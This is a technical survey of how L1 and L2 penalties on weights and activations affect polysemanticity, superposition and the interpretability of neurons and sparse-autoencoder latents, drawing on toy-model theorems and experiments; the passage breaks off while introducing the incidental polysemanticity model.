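# L1 and L2 regularisation, polysemantic neurons, and sparsity as a stand-in for interpretability

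## Features, neurons, penalties and the meanings of "sparse"

Regularisation means adding a penalty to the quantity that a neural network minimises during training, usually to keep the network's numbers small. The two most common penalties are L1, which is proportional to the sum of the numbers' absolute values, and L2, which is proportional to the sum of their squares. The L2 penalty, known as weight decay, is a routine part of training large networks. The L1 penalty is also used in interpretability research, which tries to establish what the internal parts of a network respond to and what they do. It can push small values all the way to zero, which makes the result sparse, and many researchers hope that a sparse network or a sparse code will also be easy to understand.

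Some evidence supports the hope that sparsity makes a model's components easier to interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used an L1 penalty to break up the internal activity of small language models, and found components that respond only to apostrophes, only to full stops, or only to the word "the". *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes such components as often matching particular tokens, grammatical structures or patterns of meaning. *CE-Bench* (2025), an interpretability benchmark, even includes a sparsity term in its interpretability score. Yet in a recent toy experiment, networks trained with an L2 penalty on their weights mixed features together less than networks trained with an L1 penalty, although all of them had more neurons than they needed.

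How far that result generalises depends on whether the penalty applies to weights or activations, whether individual neurons are sensible axes to inspect, and which number is used to measure tangledness. These choices are easy to overlook.

### Features and the neurons that share them

A neuron is one unit of a layer. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, usually applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and outputs the result, which is called its activation. A layer of *m* neurons turns each input into a point in *m*-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron.

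A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". A more precise definition is hard to give. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the third definition in mind, and admitted that it is slightly circular. It doesn't help with networks that have neurons to spare, because it assumes that a network with enough neurons will give each feature its own neuron, and whether this happens is in doubt. Toy experiments avoid the problem because the experimenter builds the inputs from known variables, and those variables are the features.

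A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea to 2016 work on "multifaceted" neurons, which fire for many types of input, and reserves "polysemantic" for neurons whose types of input are unrelated. Deciding whether inputs are unrelated takes judgement, which can be wrong. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), a neuron can appear to mix several concepts when the inputs that activate it merely share a word form, as the two meanings of "bank" do.

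The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network stores more features than the layer has dimensions by using directions that overlap. A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* mutually perpendicular directions, so any further feature must overlap with others, and reading out one feature then picks up some interference from those it overlaps with. The research post *Incidental polysemanticity* describes another route, which can occur even when there are enough neurons. The random starting weights happen to tie two features to the same neuron, and training then strengthens the tie.

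A neuron can also look polysemantic merely because of where the axes lie. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with two features that each occupy one neuron axis and rotates the pair by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular. Rotating back recovers the original features, so there is no superposition by the paper's definition.

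Whether the mixing matters depends on whether the neuron axes are special. Elhage and colleagues call a basis (a set of axes) privileged when something in the architecture sets it apart, typically a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately. Without such a function, one can multiply the activations by an invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the next layer's weights, and the network computes the same function on different axes. The residual stream of a transformer, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, has no privileged basis, so it makes little sense to ask whether one of its coordinates is monosemantic. A penalty can also single out the neuron axes, and L1 and L2 differ in this respect.

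The literature also uses "overcomplete" for two nearly opposite situations. An overcomplete network has a layer with more neurons than there are features to represent, and this is the case that incidental polysemanticity concerns. An overcomplete dictionary has more learned directions than the space they lie in has dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable, whatever the penalty. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) includes both conditions in the same toy model. Its input squeezes 512 features into 64 dimensions, eight features to each dimension, while some of its models have a hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, two for every feature.

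### The penalties, and what they act on

For a list of weights $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ the two penalties are

$$\text{L1: } \lambda \sum_k \lvert w_k \rvert \qquad\qquad \text{L2: } \lambda \sum_k w_k^2$$

where λ sets the strength. The difference shows in the pull on a single weight, which is the derivative of the cost. Under L1 the pull is λ whatever the size of the weight. Under L2 it is 2λ*w*, so it fades as the weight shrinks. Take λ = 0.001, a step size of 1 and no other force on the weight. A weight of 0.01 reaches zero after ten steps under L1. Under L2 it loses 0.2 per cent of its size at each step, stands at about 0.0098 after ten, and never quite arrives. A large weight of 2 feels the L2 penalty more, losing 0.004 in the first step against 0.001 under L1. Weight decay coincides with the L2 penalty under plain gradient descent, though not under optimisers such as Adam, which rescale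 the gradient of each weight.

Both penalties can instead be applied to activations, and their values then depend on the data as well as the parameters. Activations can easily be exactly zero with a ReLU, since it outputs zero for every negative input.

The best-known use of an L1 penalty on activations is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the recorded activations of a first network. Its encoder turns an activation vector **x** into a list of non-negative numbers, **c** = ReLU(*M***x** + **b**), usually longer than **x** itself. Each number is the activation of one hidden unit, or latent. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i c_i \mathbf{f}_i$, with one direction per latent. Training minimises

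$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{c} \rVert_1,$$

the squared error of the reconstruction plus α times the sum of the latents' activations, so a latent lowers the total only where it improves the reconstruction by more than it costs. Cunningham and colleagues hold every direction at a fixed length, because the autoencoder could otherwise dodge the penalty by making the activations smaller and the directions longer. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of this type on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with anything from 512 to 131,072 latents. The penalty has a side effect called shrinkage, a systematic underestimate of how active each latent should be. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, countered it by applying the L1 term only to the choice of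 which latents are on, and not to the estimate of how strongly.

No term in that loss refers to meaning. The case for expecting readable latents is geometric, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. If two coordinates are active on every input, rotating the pair allows equally good reconstruction, so no set of axes fits the data better than another. If inputs tend to activate one coordinate at a time, most rotations make the activations less sparse, so the original axes stand out. This is a good reason to expect a particular set of axes, but it takes a further step to conclude that those axes will match single concepts. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) criticise the usual evaluation of sparse autoencoders for skipping that step, since sparsity and reconstruction error leave interpretability implicit.

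Crossing the kind of penalty with its target gives four cases.

| | L1 (absolute values) | L2 (squares) |
|---|---|---|
| **On weights** | Can remove connections altogether. *Incidental polysemanticity* falls here too, for the reason given below. | Shrinks all connections in proportion to their size. Ordinary weight decay; Jermyn and colleagues apply it to the neurons' biases only. |
| **On activations** | Can silence units on a given input. The sparse autoencoders of Cunningham and colleagues and of Bricken and colleagues; the toy model in *Incidental polysemanticity*. | Lowers strong outputs most and has little effect on weak ones. |

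Applying a result about one kind of sparsity to another requires an argument. For example, an L1 penalty on a language model's weights has the same formula as an L1 penalty on an autoencoder's latents, but the first changes how the model computes, while the second changes only how the autoencoder describes the model.

The toy model in *Incidental polysemanticity* occupies two cells because of its data. Its penalty is on the hidden activations, but each input switches on exactly one feature at strength 1, the hidden layer is linear, and there are no biases, so the hidden activations for feature *i* are the weights attached to feature *i*. Summed over all inputs, the L1 penalty on the activations therefore equals the L1 penalty on the weight matrix. The two penalties would differ if inputs combined several features.

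### Three things called sparse

"Sparse" can describe the weights, the code for a single input, or the history of a single unit over many inputs.

Weights are sparse if most of them are zero. Elhage and colleagues call a representation basis-aligned if each feature's direction has a single non-zero entry, and partially basis-aligned if the directions are sparse. Both definitions concern how many neurons represent each feature, but a neuron is polysemantic if it represents several features. If ten features were all represented by the same single neuron, every direction would be as sparse as possible and the neuron would still be polysemantic.

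The sparsity of a code is the number of units active on an input. Researchers call this number L0, usually average it over many inputs, and sometimes report it as a fraction of all units. A low L0 means that only a few units represent each input, but any of those units may still have more than one meaning.

A unit can also be sparse in the sense that it fires on few inputs. Bricken and colleagues track this frequency, which they call feature density. One of their latents responds mainly to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens. Again, a unit that fires rarely need not have a single meaning. If two unrelated features are each present in one input out of 64, independently of each other, a neuron that responds to both still fires on only about one input in 32. Conversely, a unit for "this text is in English" might fire on most of a dataset and still be monosemantic.

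Average L0, the average number of active units per input, equals the sum of the units' firing frequencies. The same is true of features. Jermyn and colleagues used 512 features, each present in 1/64 of the inputs, which gives an average of 8 active features per input. But average L0 does not determine how activity is distributed across units. A layer of 512 units in which 8 are always on and 504 are dead also has an L0 of 8, although none of the live units is selective.

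Sparsity in the features of the data can increase superposition, the opposite of what people hope for from sparse codes. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so they interfere little with each other when packed together.

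### Three measures that can disagree

Jermyn and colleagues score individual neurons. They switch on one feature at a time at unit strength, record the response $a_{ij}$ of neuron *i* to feature *j*, and compute

$$r_i = \frac{\max_j a_{ij}}{\delta + \sum_j a_{ij}^{+}},$$

the largest response divided by the sum of the positive responses (the superscript + turns negative values into zero). The tiny constant δ prevents division by zero when a neuron never fires. A neuron with one feature scores 1, and a neuron that responds equally to *k* features scores 1/*k*. Jermyn and colleagues generally call a neuron monosemantic above 0.999, a cut-off that they describe as arbitrary. Because the sum omits negative responses, a neuron in a linear layer that responds with +1 to one feature and −1 to another also scores 1, although it plainly carries both. Anyone who applies *r* to features stored as opposite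 pairs has to allow for this.

The mean absolute cosine ignores neurons and compares learned directions with one another, for instance those of an autoencoder's decoder. For *m* directions $\mathbf{d}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{d}_m$ it is

$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \lvert \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j) \rvert,$$

which is 0 when all the directions are perpendicular and 1 when they all lie along one line. It requires no knowledge of the true features, so one can compute it for any autoencoder. The price is that a low value says little about meaning. Random directions in a space of 512 dimensions average about 0.035. An overcomplete dictionary, on the other hand, cannot reach 0 however well it matches the features: a regular pentagon in the plane scores 0.56.

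Mencattini and colleagues compare learned directions with the truth. They assume a known set of concept directions, find for each learned direction *i* its largest squared cosine with any concept, $s_i$, and average the shortfalls from 1:

$$P(C) = \frac{(1 - s_1) + (1 - s_2) + \cdots + (1 - s_m)}{m}.$$

A learned direction that coincides with a concept, up to sign, contributes 0. A direction halfway between two perpendicular concepts has a squared cosine of 1/2 with each and contributes 0.5.

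Two features and two neurons are enough to set these measures against each other. Store the features along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which is the rotated arrangement of Shi and colleagues. The cosine between the two directions is 0, so by that measure nothing overlaps. Yet the first neuron responds equally to both features and scores *r* = 0.5. (The second neuron responds to them with opposite signs and so scores 1.)

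An autoencoder might learn two directions from this layer. If they are the feature directions, the mean absolute cosine and P(C) are both 0. If they are the neuron axes, the mean absolute cosine is still 0, but P(C) rises to 0.5 because each axis lies halfway between the features. If the autoencoder learns the first feature twice and misses the second, the mean absolute cosine is 1, the worst possible value, but P(C) is 0, the best possible value, because P(C) penalises mixing features but not missing them.

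Both *r* and P(C) require known features, which only synthetic data provide. For language models, researchers mostly use automated scores instead, in which another model writes a description of a latent from examples and then tries to predict from it where the latent will fire.

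## What each penalty does to the placement of features

For a single layer of weights, L1 gives sparse solutions and L2 spreads the weight across neurons, as is usually said. Suppose an output has to equal 4 times some signal, and two hidden neurons carry that signal, the first at full strength and the second at 90 per cent. The L1 penalty is smallest when the first neuron has a weight of 4 and the second has a weight of 0, whereas the L2 penalty is smallest when the split is almost even, with weights of 2.21 and 1.99.

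However, training also adjusts the hidden layer, and a network can often compute the same function with its features arranged across the neurons in many different ways. A penalty influences the arrangement only if it is lower for some arrangements than for others. The L2 penalty is the same for all of them in some networks, but in others it is lowest when each neuron carries a single feature.

### Rotating a linear hidden layer

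In a hidden layer without a nonlinearity, one can rotate the features relative to the neurons and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, so the output stays the same. The L2 penalty also stays the same, whether it applies to the weights or the activations, because it is a sum of squared lengths and rotations preserve lengths. An L2 penalty therefore gives no advantage to single-feature neurons in a linear layer, however many neurons the layer has. Plain gradient descent doesn't favour them either, because if the random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so are the final ones.

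Unlike the L2 penalty, the L1 penalty changes when the weights are rotated. In an illustrative layer with two features and two neurons, where each feature has its own neuron and a weight of 1, the weight matrix contains two ones and two zeros, so both penalties equal 2. After a 45-degree rotation, all four entries have size 0.71. Their squares still add up to 2, but their absolute values add up to 2.83. Even a 10-degree rotation raises the L1 penalty to 2.32. An L1 penalty on the weights therefore favours the neuron axes in a layer where nothing else does. The L1 term has this effect in the toy model of *Incidental polysemanticity*, which has a linear hidden layer.

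An L2 penalty on the weights still affects the angles between features. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, prove this for a linear autoencoder that must recover its inputs exactly. Let $\mathbf{u}_j$ be the direction along which the hidden layer stores feature $j$, and hold the lengths of these directions fixed. The incoming weights then have a constant cost. The outgoing weights have to read back each feature while ignoring the others, and their squared cost is at least

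$$\sum_j \frac{1}{\lvert \mathbf{u}_j \rvert^2},$$

a minimum that they reach only when the directions are perpendicular. For illustration, two features of length 1 at right angles need outgoing weights with a squared cost of 2, and at 60 degrees the cost is 2.67. Weight decay therefore pushes features apart, but it doesn't matter to the cost whether the resulting perpendicular directions lie on the neuron axes.

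Moving those two features from 60 degrees to a right angle would lower their mean absolute cosine from 0.5 to 0 but need not improve the neuron score *r*. Another measure, capacity, is as blind to rotation as the cosine. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature *i* as the fraction of a dimension that the network devotes to it,

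$$C_i = \frac{(\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_i)^2}{\sum_j (\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_j)^2}.$$

Two perpendicular features each have a capacity of 1 in any orientation, while the pair at 60 degrees would have 0.8 each.

The L1 result above concerned weights. Whether an L1 penalty on activations favours aligning each feature with its own neuron depends on how often the features are present. For example, suppose two independent features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so both are active on practically every input. The aligned code has a mean L1 activity of 1.00, while a code rotated by 45 degrees, which mixes the features, has 0.94 and so incurs a lower penalty. If each feature is present in fewer than about 88 per cent of inputs, the aligned code has the lower penalty. Sparse features are well below that threshold, so L1 favours aligning them.

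Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, tested the dense case by training small linear networks on data generated from six independent factors, their term for the known variables behind the data. Each factor was drawn uniformly and was therefore always present. An L1 penalty on the activations did not produce single-factor neurons at any strength they tried. They explain that the points with equal L1 penalty form a diamond, and a square cloud of data fits best inside a diamond when it stands on its corner. An L1 penalty on the weights did not separate the factors either. A likely reason is that the networks received rotated mixtures of the factors, so sparse weights would tie each neuron to a few mixed inputs rather than to a single factor.

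### Non-negative activations

The rotation argument fails when activations cannot be negative, as with a ReLU. Most rotations would make some activations negative, so the network would have to add a constant (a bias) to raise them above zero, which increases activity.

If two independent features are uniform on [0, 1], an aligned code, with one neuron for each feature, has a total mean squared activity of 0.67. A rotated code has one neuron for $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and one for $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and the second needs a shift of 0.71 to stay non-negative. Its total mean squared activity is 1.17. A mean square is a variance plus a squared mean. The variances add up to 0.17 in both codes, because neither rotation nor shifting changes their total, but the squared means add up to 0.5 in the aligned code and 1.0 in the rotated one. When activations must be non-negative, an L2 penalty on them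 therefore favours the aligned code. An L1 penalty does too, since the mean activities add up to 1.00 in the aligned code and 1.41 in the rotated one.

Whittington and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their first theorem assumes independent factors with mean zero, the same variance σ², and the same range from −*a* to *a*. The neurons are linear functions of the factors plus a bias, no neuron is ever negative, and the total variance of the neurons has a fixed value *C*, without which the layer could save energy by falling silent. If $M_{jk}$ is the weight of factor *k* on neuron *j*, the smallest possible mean squared activity for given weights is

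$$\Bigl(1 + \frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\Bigr) C \;+\; a^2 \sum_j \sum_{k \neq l} \lvert M_{jk} \rvert \lvert M_{jl} \rvert.$$

The first term is constant. The second is zero only if no neuron has weights on two factors, so every code that minimises their sum consists of single-factor neurons. The example above fits the formula. With a = 1/2, σ² = 1/12 and C = 1/6, the first term is 0.67, and the second adds 0.5 for the rotated code.

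The absolute values come from the bias. Independent factors can all take their worst values at once, so neuron *j* needs a bias of $a \sum_k \lvert M_{jk} \rvert$, or *a* times the L1 norm of its weights, to keep its activation non-negative. The L2 penalty on activity squares this bias, so it contains an L1-type penalty on each neuron's incoming weights.

L1 and L2 penalties on activity both favour the aligned code in the two-feature example, but for different reasons. We can turn the mixed code into the aligned one by splitting each mixed neuron into two single-feature neurons, then merging the neurons that carry the same feature.

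| Code for two features uniform on [0, 1] (illustrative) | Mean squared activity (L2) | Mean activity (L1) |
|---|---|---|
| Two mixed neurons | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Four single-feature neurons, two for each feature | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| Two single-feature neurons | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The entire reduction in the L2 penalty comes from the split, which lowers the number of features per neuron, while the entire reduction in the L1 penalty comes from the merger, which lowers the number of neurons per feature. An L1 penalty on activity therefore reduces polysemanticity here only indirectly, by penalising features that are spread over several neurons. If two non-negative features each use only one neuron, the L1 penalty is the same whether they share a neuron or use separate ones. This matters in winner-take-all training, where features compete for neurons until each feature uses only one.

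In the first theorem, the neurons have direct access to the factors. In the second, the network receives only mixtures of them, and the mixing must preserve right angles and scale every factor equally. The neurons must predict the observed data exactly through a linear read-out whose weights have a fixed squared norm. Under those conditions, the non-negative codes with the lowest penalty again have at most one factor per neuron, and they represent every factor.

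The published statement of the second theorem was too strong. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the proof, and the corrected version adds two assumptions, a fixed read-out norm and neurons that are linear functions of the factors. The original required only a finite read-out norm, so no code minimises activity, because the network can keep shrinking the activations while enlarging the read-out weights. The theorem is also false without the linearity assumption. The correction gives a counterexample with two factors uniform on [−1, 1] and four ReLU neurons. One pair of neurons carries the positive and negative parts of $(e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and the other pair does the same for $(e_1 - e_2)/\sqrt{2}$, so each neuron responds to both factors. No neuron needs a bias, because one neuron of a pair is active whenever the other is at zero. The mean squared activity is 2/3, compared with 4/3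 for the best linear code with the same read-out norm.

This is a serious restriction, since ReLU networks can use such pairs. But the counterexample does not imply that mixing is better. If the four neurons carry the positive and negative parts of $e_1$ and $e_2$, the mean squared activity is also 2/3 and the read-out norm is the same. The rotational symmetry of the linear layer has returned, so L2 again penalises the two codes equally.

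The evidence for nonlinear networks is therefore experimental. Whittington and colleagues first trained heavily overcomplete linear networks on the six-factor data, with 188 hidden neurons, or about 31 for each factor. They applied L2 penalties to the activations and the weights, and also penalised negative activations. To measure mixing, they computed each active neuron's mutual information with every factor, divided the largest value by the total, and averaged over neurons. Like *r*, this score does not fall when several neurons carry the same factor. Neurons specialised in single factors only when all three penalties were applied. Networks with five hidden ReLU layers also separated the factors in every layer when the inputs were linear mixtures. When the researchers cubed the inputs, the early layers stayed mixed and only the later ones separated the factors.

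They also trained variational autoencoders, which compress images into a small random code, on pictures of coloured shapes with six underlying factors. They used no separate activity penalty because the standard loss already limits the size of the code. Stronger weight decay separated the factors better, and so did adding a ReLU to the code. They measured separation with the mutual information gap, a stricter measure that gives a lower score if two units share one factor.

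### Features that cannot occur together

Dorrell and colleagues show that features do not have to be independent for each neuron to represent only one. They consider a linear autoencoder with non-negative activations, more neurons than features, exact reconstruction, and L2 penalties on both activations and weights. Their theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition on the data for every neuron to represent one feature in the code with the lowest total penalty. The condition depends on the correlations between features and on which extreme combinations of values occur in the data, but not on the relative strength of the two penalties.

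The reason is again the bias. For two uncorrelated features with mean zero, let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the biases that two separate neurons would need, and *b* the bias of one neuron that mixes them. Mixing is cheaper when

$$b^2 < b_1^2 + b_2^2.$$

If both features can reach their lowest values on the same input, the mixed neuron needs $b = b_1 + b_2$, whose square is always larger than the right-hand side, so separate neurons have a lower penalty. If the features never reach their lowest values together, a smaller bias is enough, and mixing can give a lower penalty.

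Suppose there are four equally common inputs, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Separate neurons each need a bias of 1 to stay non-negative, and their total mean squared activity is 3. The neurons of the 45-degree code each need a bias of only 0.71, and their total is 2. The mixed code therefore has the lower total even though only one feature is ever active at a time. If the four corners, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), are added as very rare inputs, the mixed neurons need twice the bias, and their total rises to about 5, compared with about 3 for the separate neurons.

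The effect also appears in training. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which deleting a single point switched the best code from separate to mixed neurons. In a nonlinear test, they trained ReLU networks on images with one lit pixel to report which region the pixel was in and where it lay within that region, each as a number from one to nine. When these two variables were independent, the hidden neurons specialised in one of them with L2 penalties on activations and weights, but not without the penalties. Removing corner combinations from the data caused increasing mixing, while removing the diagonal did not, even though it changed the data more drastically. They measured specialisation by how far each neuron's information about the variables concentrated on one of them, after allowing for the information the variables share.

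This sensitivity to rare inputs comes partly from requiring exact reconstruction. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the best code ignored points with very low probability. They also extend the central result, that separate neurons are best when all the extreme combinations occur, to activity penalties other than L2, but for those penalties they have only a sufficient condition, not a necessary one.

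Sparse features that are never negative are an easier case than the four-point example, because "both absent" is then the commonest input of all and the lows coincide constantly. What remains is the cost of sharing a neuron when both features are present. The squared activity of a shared neuron is

$$(x_1 + x_2)^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + 2x_1x_2,$$

so an L2 penalty on activity charges extra for sharing in proportion to how often, and how strongly, the features occur together. If they never do, sharing is free as far as the activations are concerned.

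Whittington and colleagues prove a separate theorem for categories, of which exactly one is active on each input. If the categories are equally common, the activations are non-negative, the read-out has a fixed norm and the data meet a mild condition, the code with the lowest penalty stores the categories along perpendicular directions. Each neuron then represents at most one category, because a neuron shared by two non-negative directions would make their dot product positive, and perpendicular directions have a dot product of zero. In an experiment with six categories and ten hidden units, the L2 penalties with non-negativity separated the categories, and so did an L1 penalty on the activations, although L1 had failed to separate factors that were always present.

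### Rescaling the weights of a ReLU neuron

The theorems above rely on a penalty on activity, but ordinary training of large networks penalises only the weights. In a network with one hidden ReLU layer, weight decay resembles L1 in a way that isn't obvious.

A neuron with incoming weights **w** and outgoing weight *a* contributes $a\,\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x})$ to the output. Multiplying **w** by a positive number and dividing *a* by the same number leaves the contribution unchanged, because a ReLU passes a positive factor straight through. But it does change the cost of weight decay, which for one neuron is

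$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(a^2 + \lvert \mathbf{w} \rvert^2\bigr) = \lvert a \rvert \lvert \mathbf{w} \rvert + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\lvert a \rvert - \lvert \mathbf{w} \rvert\bigr)^2.$$

The last term is never negative, so the penalty is at least $\lvert a \rvert \lvert \mathbf{w} \rvert$, and it equals that product when $\lvert a \rvert = \lvert \mathbf{w} \rvert$. For example, a neuron with $a = 4$ and $\lvert \mathbf{w} \rvert = 1$ has a penalty of 8.5. Rescaling both to 2 lowers the penalty to 4 without changing what the neuron computes. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the task loss leaves the difference between $a^2$ and $\lvert \mathbf{w} \rvert^2$ unchanged and weight decay steadily shrinks it, so training moves the neuron toward this balance.

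We can call the product $\lvert a \rvert \lvert \mathbf{w} \rvert$ the neuron's strength. At the balance point, the L2 penalty on all the weights equals the sum of the neurons' strengths. Since strengths are non-negative, this sum is an L1 penalty on whole neurons instead of single weights. In the example of two neurons that carry the same signal, the L2 penalty applied only to the outgoing weights, and it split the work almost evenly. If weight decay covers both layers, the lowest-penalty solution puts all the work on the more useful neuron, as L1 did. The rule that L1 is sparse and L2 is spread out therefore holds for a single layer of weights, or for a network whose first layer is frozen, but not for a ReLU network that trains both layers under weight decay.

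Weight decay does not necessarily produce monosemantic neurons. The sparsity is in the number of neurons, and the length $\lvert \mathbf{w} \rvert$ within each neuron is still an ordinary L2 length, which does not favour a single input. Two illustrative tasks with non-negative features give opposite results. If the network has one output, the sum $x_1 + x_2$, then one neuron that reads both features has a strength of 1.41, while two separate neurons have a combined strength of 2. Weight decay favours the shared neuron, which scores *r* = 0.5. If the network has to return $x_1$ and $x_2$ as separate outputs, two single-feature neurons again have a combined strength of 2. The 45-degree code without biases needs three neurons, because $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ can be negative and therefore needs two, and their combined strength is 3. Weight decay now favours the aligned code. But if the network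 has biases and they carry no penalty, a shift can replace the third neuron, and the two codes tie again at 2. A penalty on activity would break the tie in favour of the aligned code, as in the earlier calculation of 0.67 against 1.17.

An L1 penalty on the individual weights of both layers favours using fewer neurons, even where weight decay is neutral. Suppose each neuron has one incoming weight. After rescaling, its L1 penalty is twice the square root of its strength. The penalty is then 4 for one neuron of strength 4 and 5.66 for two copies of strength 2, whereas weight decay gives 4 in either case. In the task with a single summed output, the L1 penalty is also lower for the shared neuron than for separate neurons, at 2.83 against 4. When spare neurons are available, a penalty that reduces the number in use doesn't obviously help monosemanticity.

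### Neurons tuned to a single frequency

The clearest case of an L2-type constraint leading to specialised neurons is modular addition, in which a network receives two numbers *a* and *b* and must output the remainder of *a* + *b* after division by a prime *p*. Trained networks tend to learn weights that form cosines when plotted against the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1. To explain this, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that, for one type of network, the best solution under a norm constraint has exactly one frequency per neuron.

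The network has one hidden layer, no biases, and neurons that square their input. Each neuron has three lists of *p* weights: *u* for the first number, *v* for the second and *w* for the outputs. It contributes $(u_a + v_b)^2\, w_c$ to the score of each possible answer *c*. The margin on an input is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of a wrong one, and the network's margin is the smallest of these over all inputs. The theorem concerns networks with the largest possible margin for a given size of weights. Training with a vanishingly small penalty leads to such networks if it finds the global minimum.

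"Size" here is the $L_{2,3}$ norm, which cubes the L2 length of each neuron's weights and adds up the cubes (a final cube root does not affect which network is best). The cube makes this the counterpart of weight decay in a ReLU network. Doubling all the weights of a squaring neuron multiplies its contribution by eight, so its cubed length grows in proportion to its contribution. Doubling all the weights of a ReLU neuron multiplies its contribution by four, so there the squared length, which weight decay uses, grows in proportion. In both cases the constraint is L2 within a neuron and L1-like across neurons.

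In every maximum-margin network with at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons, each active neuron's *u*, *v* and *w* are cosines of the same frequency, and the phases of *u* and *v* add up to that of *w*. Such a network also has at least one neuron for each of the (*p* − 1)/2 possible frequencies. For *p* = 71, it has at least 280 neurons for 35 frequencies. If one counts the frequencies as the features, the network is overcomplete and none of its neurons is polysemantic.

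The proof uses the fact that the L2 length of a list of weights equals, up to a constant, the L2 length of its list of frequency components. The norm constraint therefore treats all frequencies alike, as it treats all rotations alike, but the task breaks this symmetry. Averaged over inputs, a neuron's contribution to the margin is a sum with one term per frequency, and each term is the product of the three matching components of *u*, *v* and *w*. This sum is larger when the neuron's weights are concentrated on one frequency. In an illustrative case, a neuron that divides its squared length equally between two frequencies contributes only 71 per cent as much to the margin as a neuron with all of it on one. Two neurons with one frequency each can share the network's total norm without any loss of margin.

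Morwani and colleagues then trained networks on addition modulo 71. They measured each neuron's specialisation as the share of its input weights, by squared size, that belongs to its strongest frequency. For squaring neurons under the $L_{2,3}$ penalty, the share was almost exactly 1, as the theorem predicts. For most ReLU neurons under an ordinary L2 penalty, a case the theorem doesn't cover, it was near 0.9. Most neurons were thus nearly pure under plain weight decay, but the result doesn't show how much of the purity comes from the penalty and how much from the task.

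These neurons are specialised only when the features are frequencies. If the features were the 71 numbers, a squaring neuron with cosine weights would respond to nearly all of them and score about *r* = 0.03. Its weights are not sparse either. A cosine spread over 71 inputs with an L2 norm of 1 has an L1 norm of about 7.6, while a vector with the same L2 norm and a single nonzero weight has an L1 norm of 1. An L1 penalty on the weights would therefore discourage the wave features that make this network intelligible.

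A second theorem in the same paper gives the opposite combination of sparse weights and mixed neurons. The task is to compute the parity of *k* relevant bits among *n*, each equal to 1 or −1, with neurons that raise their input to the *k*-th power. Under the matching norm, every active neuron in a maximum-margin network has exactly zero weight on each irrelevant bit and equal-sized weights on all *k* relevant ones. Morwani and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a trained network with ten bits, four of them relevant. The L2-type constraint removed six of a neuron's ten input connections without any L1 term on individual weights, yet each neuron responds to four independent input variables. A neuron connected to only one bit would contribute nothing, because the fourth power of its input is the same whether the bit is 1 or −1.

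## How an L1 penalty can put two features on one neuron

Most of the theorems above describe the network with the lowest penalty. When several arrangements of features tie for the lowest penalty, the random starting weights and the course of training determine which one the network reaches. *Incidental polysemanticity*, which Victor Lecomte, Kushal Thaman, Trevor Chow and Rylan Schaeffer posted in November 2023, analyses a case in which an L1 penalty leaves pairs of features sharing neurons while other neurons go unused. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a later workshop paper on the same work, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues named noise inside the network as a second cause.

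### A network with neurons to spare

The network is an autoencoder with *n* inputs, one for each feature, and a hidden layer of *m* neurons, with *m* at least as large as *n*. The same weight matrix *W* encodes and decodes, there are no biases, and only the output layer has a ReLU:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \text{ReLU}(W W^\top \mathbf{x}).$$

Row $W_i$ of the matrix is the code for feature *i*, and its entry $W_{ik}$ is the weight between feature *i* and neuron *k*. Each training input has one active feature, with value 1, so the hidden activations are $W_i$ and output *j* is $\text{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)$.

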